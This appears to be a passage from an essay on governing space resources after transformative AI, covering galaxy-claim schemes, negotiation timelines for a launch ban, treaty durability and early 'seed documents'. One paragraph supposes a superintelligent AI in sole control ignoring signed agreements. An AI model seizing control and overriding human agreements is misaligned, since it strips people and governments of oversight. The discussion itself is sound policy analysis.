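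One reader of Forethought's proposal suggests testing the rules inside the solar system. Everyone's resources would grow tenfold at a time, with a pause after each step to see what went wrong. The reader counts about seven more steps before people reach their share of a Dyson swarm, but measured by energy, there are about 13 from today. A leader could probably launch a light probe after about two steps, so the trial would also need a launch ban.

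### Dividing up the galaxies

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* plan describes who might own what. Astral Codex Ten reports that the team moved its discussion of galaxy auctions out of the main text because it feared Washington policymakers would find the idea too strange.

In the scenario, delegates negotiate a treaty for the cosmos with help from superintelligent AI. Each person receives a claim worth, on average, about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, or roughly two galaxies. People can sell their claims for assets on Earth. Universal rules forbid slavery and torture, and superintelligent AI would help work out their exact boundaries. About 10% of the resources would go to people who had behaved altruistically. The supplement also raises the possibility of a waiting period before anyone could sell, and of distributing 10% of resources now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium.

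Critics object that free sales would make today's inequality permanent. One rough estimate values all the galaxies at about as much as all the wealth on Earth, which makes each worth around $25,000. At that price, a person with $1 billion could buy 40,000. The plan allows the wealthy to end up with more on the grounds that everyone would be rich by 2026 standards. But energy could extend life as well as provide luxuries, so someone with 1,000 galaxies might be able to live about 1,000 times as long as someone with one. Critics also worry that people who expect the division to follow wealth will take reckless risks to get rich before it happens.

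Russia's experience after the fall of the Soviet Union suggests that many people would sell their claims, though some readers of the plan expect few sales because nobody could afford to buy most of the claims. The Russian government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, many people sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled much of the economy. A ban on selling claims, like the one that already covers most pension rights, would avoid this. Another option is to allot only the nearest 1,000 light-years now and leave later rounds to future generations. Both seem better than unrestricted sales, which would be very hard to reverse once probes had left.

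Some readers also object that owners could use AI to keep their galaxies committed to one creed forever. Defenders reply that the likely alternative is a war over whose values win, and that religious tolerance has worked better than religious wars.

A treaty also has to last. If the first owners paid very little, whoever held power a thousand years later might declare the auction unfair and cancel it, or shoot down the owners' probes.

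### How long an agreement takes

International agreements can take years to negotiate. Intelsat's permanent agreements came into force in 1973, nine years after its founding countries signed interim ones and four years after they began negotiating the permanent terms. The Outer Space Treaty also took nine years if counted from 1958, when the United Nations set up its committee on space, though the committee had other work in that time.

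Some agreements are reached much faster. As *Carving up the future* recounts, Spain and Portugal agreed to divide the Americas between them within 15 months of Columbus's return in 1493. Only two parties were involved, and they did not consult the people who lived there.

The table shows the latest time that negotiators could start if an agreement had to be in force before the leader could launch.

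| Time needed to agree | Fast version | Middle version | Slow version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 months, like Spain and Portugal | 4 years after transformative AI | 18 years after | 42 years after |
| 4 years, like Intelsat's permanent terms | 1½ years after | 15 years after | 39 years after |
| 9 years, like Intelsat's whole process | 3½ years before | 10 years after | 34 years after |

If transformative AI arrived at the start of 2030 and the fast version followed, a nine-year negotiation would have had to begin in the middle of 2026. Only a quick deal between a few powers could still be ready in time. But in the fast version, smaller countries can launch about six months after the leader, so the deal would soon cover too few of the countries that could launch. It would need simple terms for others to join, and the leading powers would have to start recruiting them immediately.

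Intelsat's interim terms are a good model for a launch ban. They set a deadline for proposing permanent terms but stayed in force until the permanent ones replaced them. A ban that worked the same way would avoid the danger of an expiry date that everyone could prepare for, though it would need firm deadlines for talks so that it didn't become permanent by default.

The agreement would also have to last. Astral Codex Ten points out that the START nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia held for a few decades, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. In the middle version, a ban signed when transformative AI arrived would have to last 19 years before the leader could break it and 24 before many others could. START's record suggests this is possible, but inspectors would be monitoring far more than missiles, in an economy that was doubling every year.

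AI could draft terms, translate and check compliance faster than people, but it may not do much to speed up parliaments, or governments that gain by stalling. 80,000 Hours warns that seriously delaying activity in space can require more agreement between countries than is feasible, and suggests settling questions such as property disputes and weapons limits in advance.

### Would rules made now last?

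Some people think work on these rules before transformative AI is largely wasted. If a superintelligent AI ends up in sole control, it may ignore whatever governments have signed. *On owning galaxies* argues that expecting today's property rights to survive is a failure of imagination. If things go well instead, people will have much better advisers and can write better rules. One critic of *AI 2040* asked why its delegates negotiate before having their superintelligent assistants work out the ideal arrangement.

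The scenario's team replied that handing most of these questions to AI is basically right, and that they wrote concrete answers to show what a solution might look like. They also conceded that making AI good at philosophy may be very difficult and may not happen by default, which is a reason not to leave everything until later. Forethought lists space governance among the grand challenges of an intelligence explosion, and separately asks which of those challenges people could leave to aligned superintelligence.

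*Carving up the future* argues for starting early, partly because people in power will be confused and short of time, so they will borrow ideas and wording that already exist. It recommends publishing "seed documents" now. The first Geneva Convention, which governments signed in 1864, grew out of concrete proposals in a book by Henri Dunant, a Swiss businessman who had seen the aftermath of a battle in 1859. The drafters of the American constitution similarly borrowed from John Locke.

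Early rules can also create owners, who then defend what they have. Forethought warns that a country could make a temporary lead permanent by grabbing unowned resources in the solar system. Whoever holds the best asteroids or the largest solar arrays when transformative AI arrives will have a head start and probably a legal claim. Rules for mining and power in space are therefore much more likely to last than rules for distant galaxies, which nobody can yet occupy. Similarly, the line Spain and Portugal drew lasted where one of them settled, as Portugal did in Brazil, but England and France ignored it elsewhere.

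*Carving up the future* accepts that early rules can be bad. Spain and Portugal, for example, had no maps of the land they were dividing, which Columbus still insisted was Asia. The article recommends agreeing on how to decide and on ruling out a few outcomes that nearly everyone rejects, such as immortal dictators, while leaving the rest open. *Influencing United Nations space governance* similarly says that institutions must stay flexible enough to respond to future risks.

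Governments could apply this advice by agreeing now on the definition of a self-replicating probe, the power threshold for inspections and a date for further talks, and leaving the division of galaxies and the nightwatchman's code for later. No space installation is anywhere near a trillion watts, so governments would give up almost nothing today by accepting a rule that opens installations of that size to foreign inspectors. The rule will be much harder to pass once several companies own installations that large.
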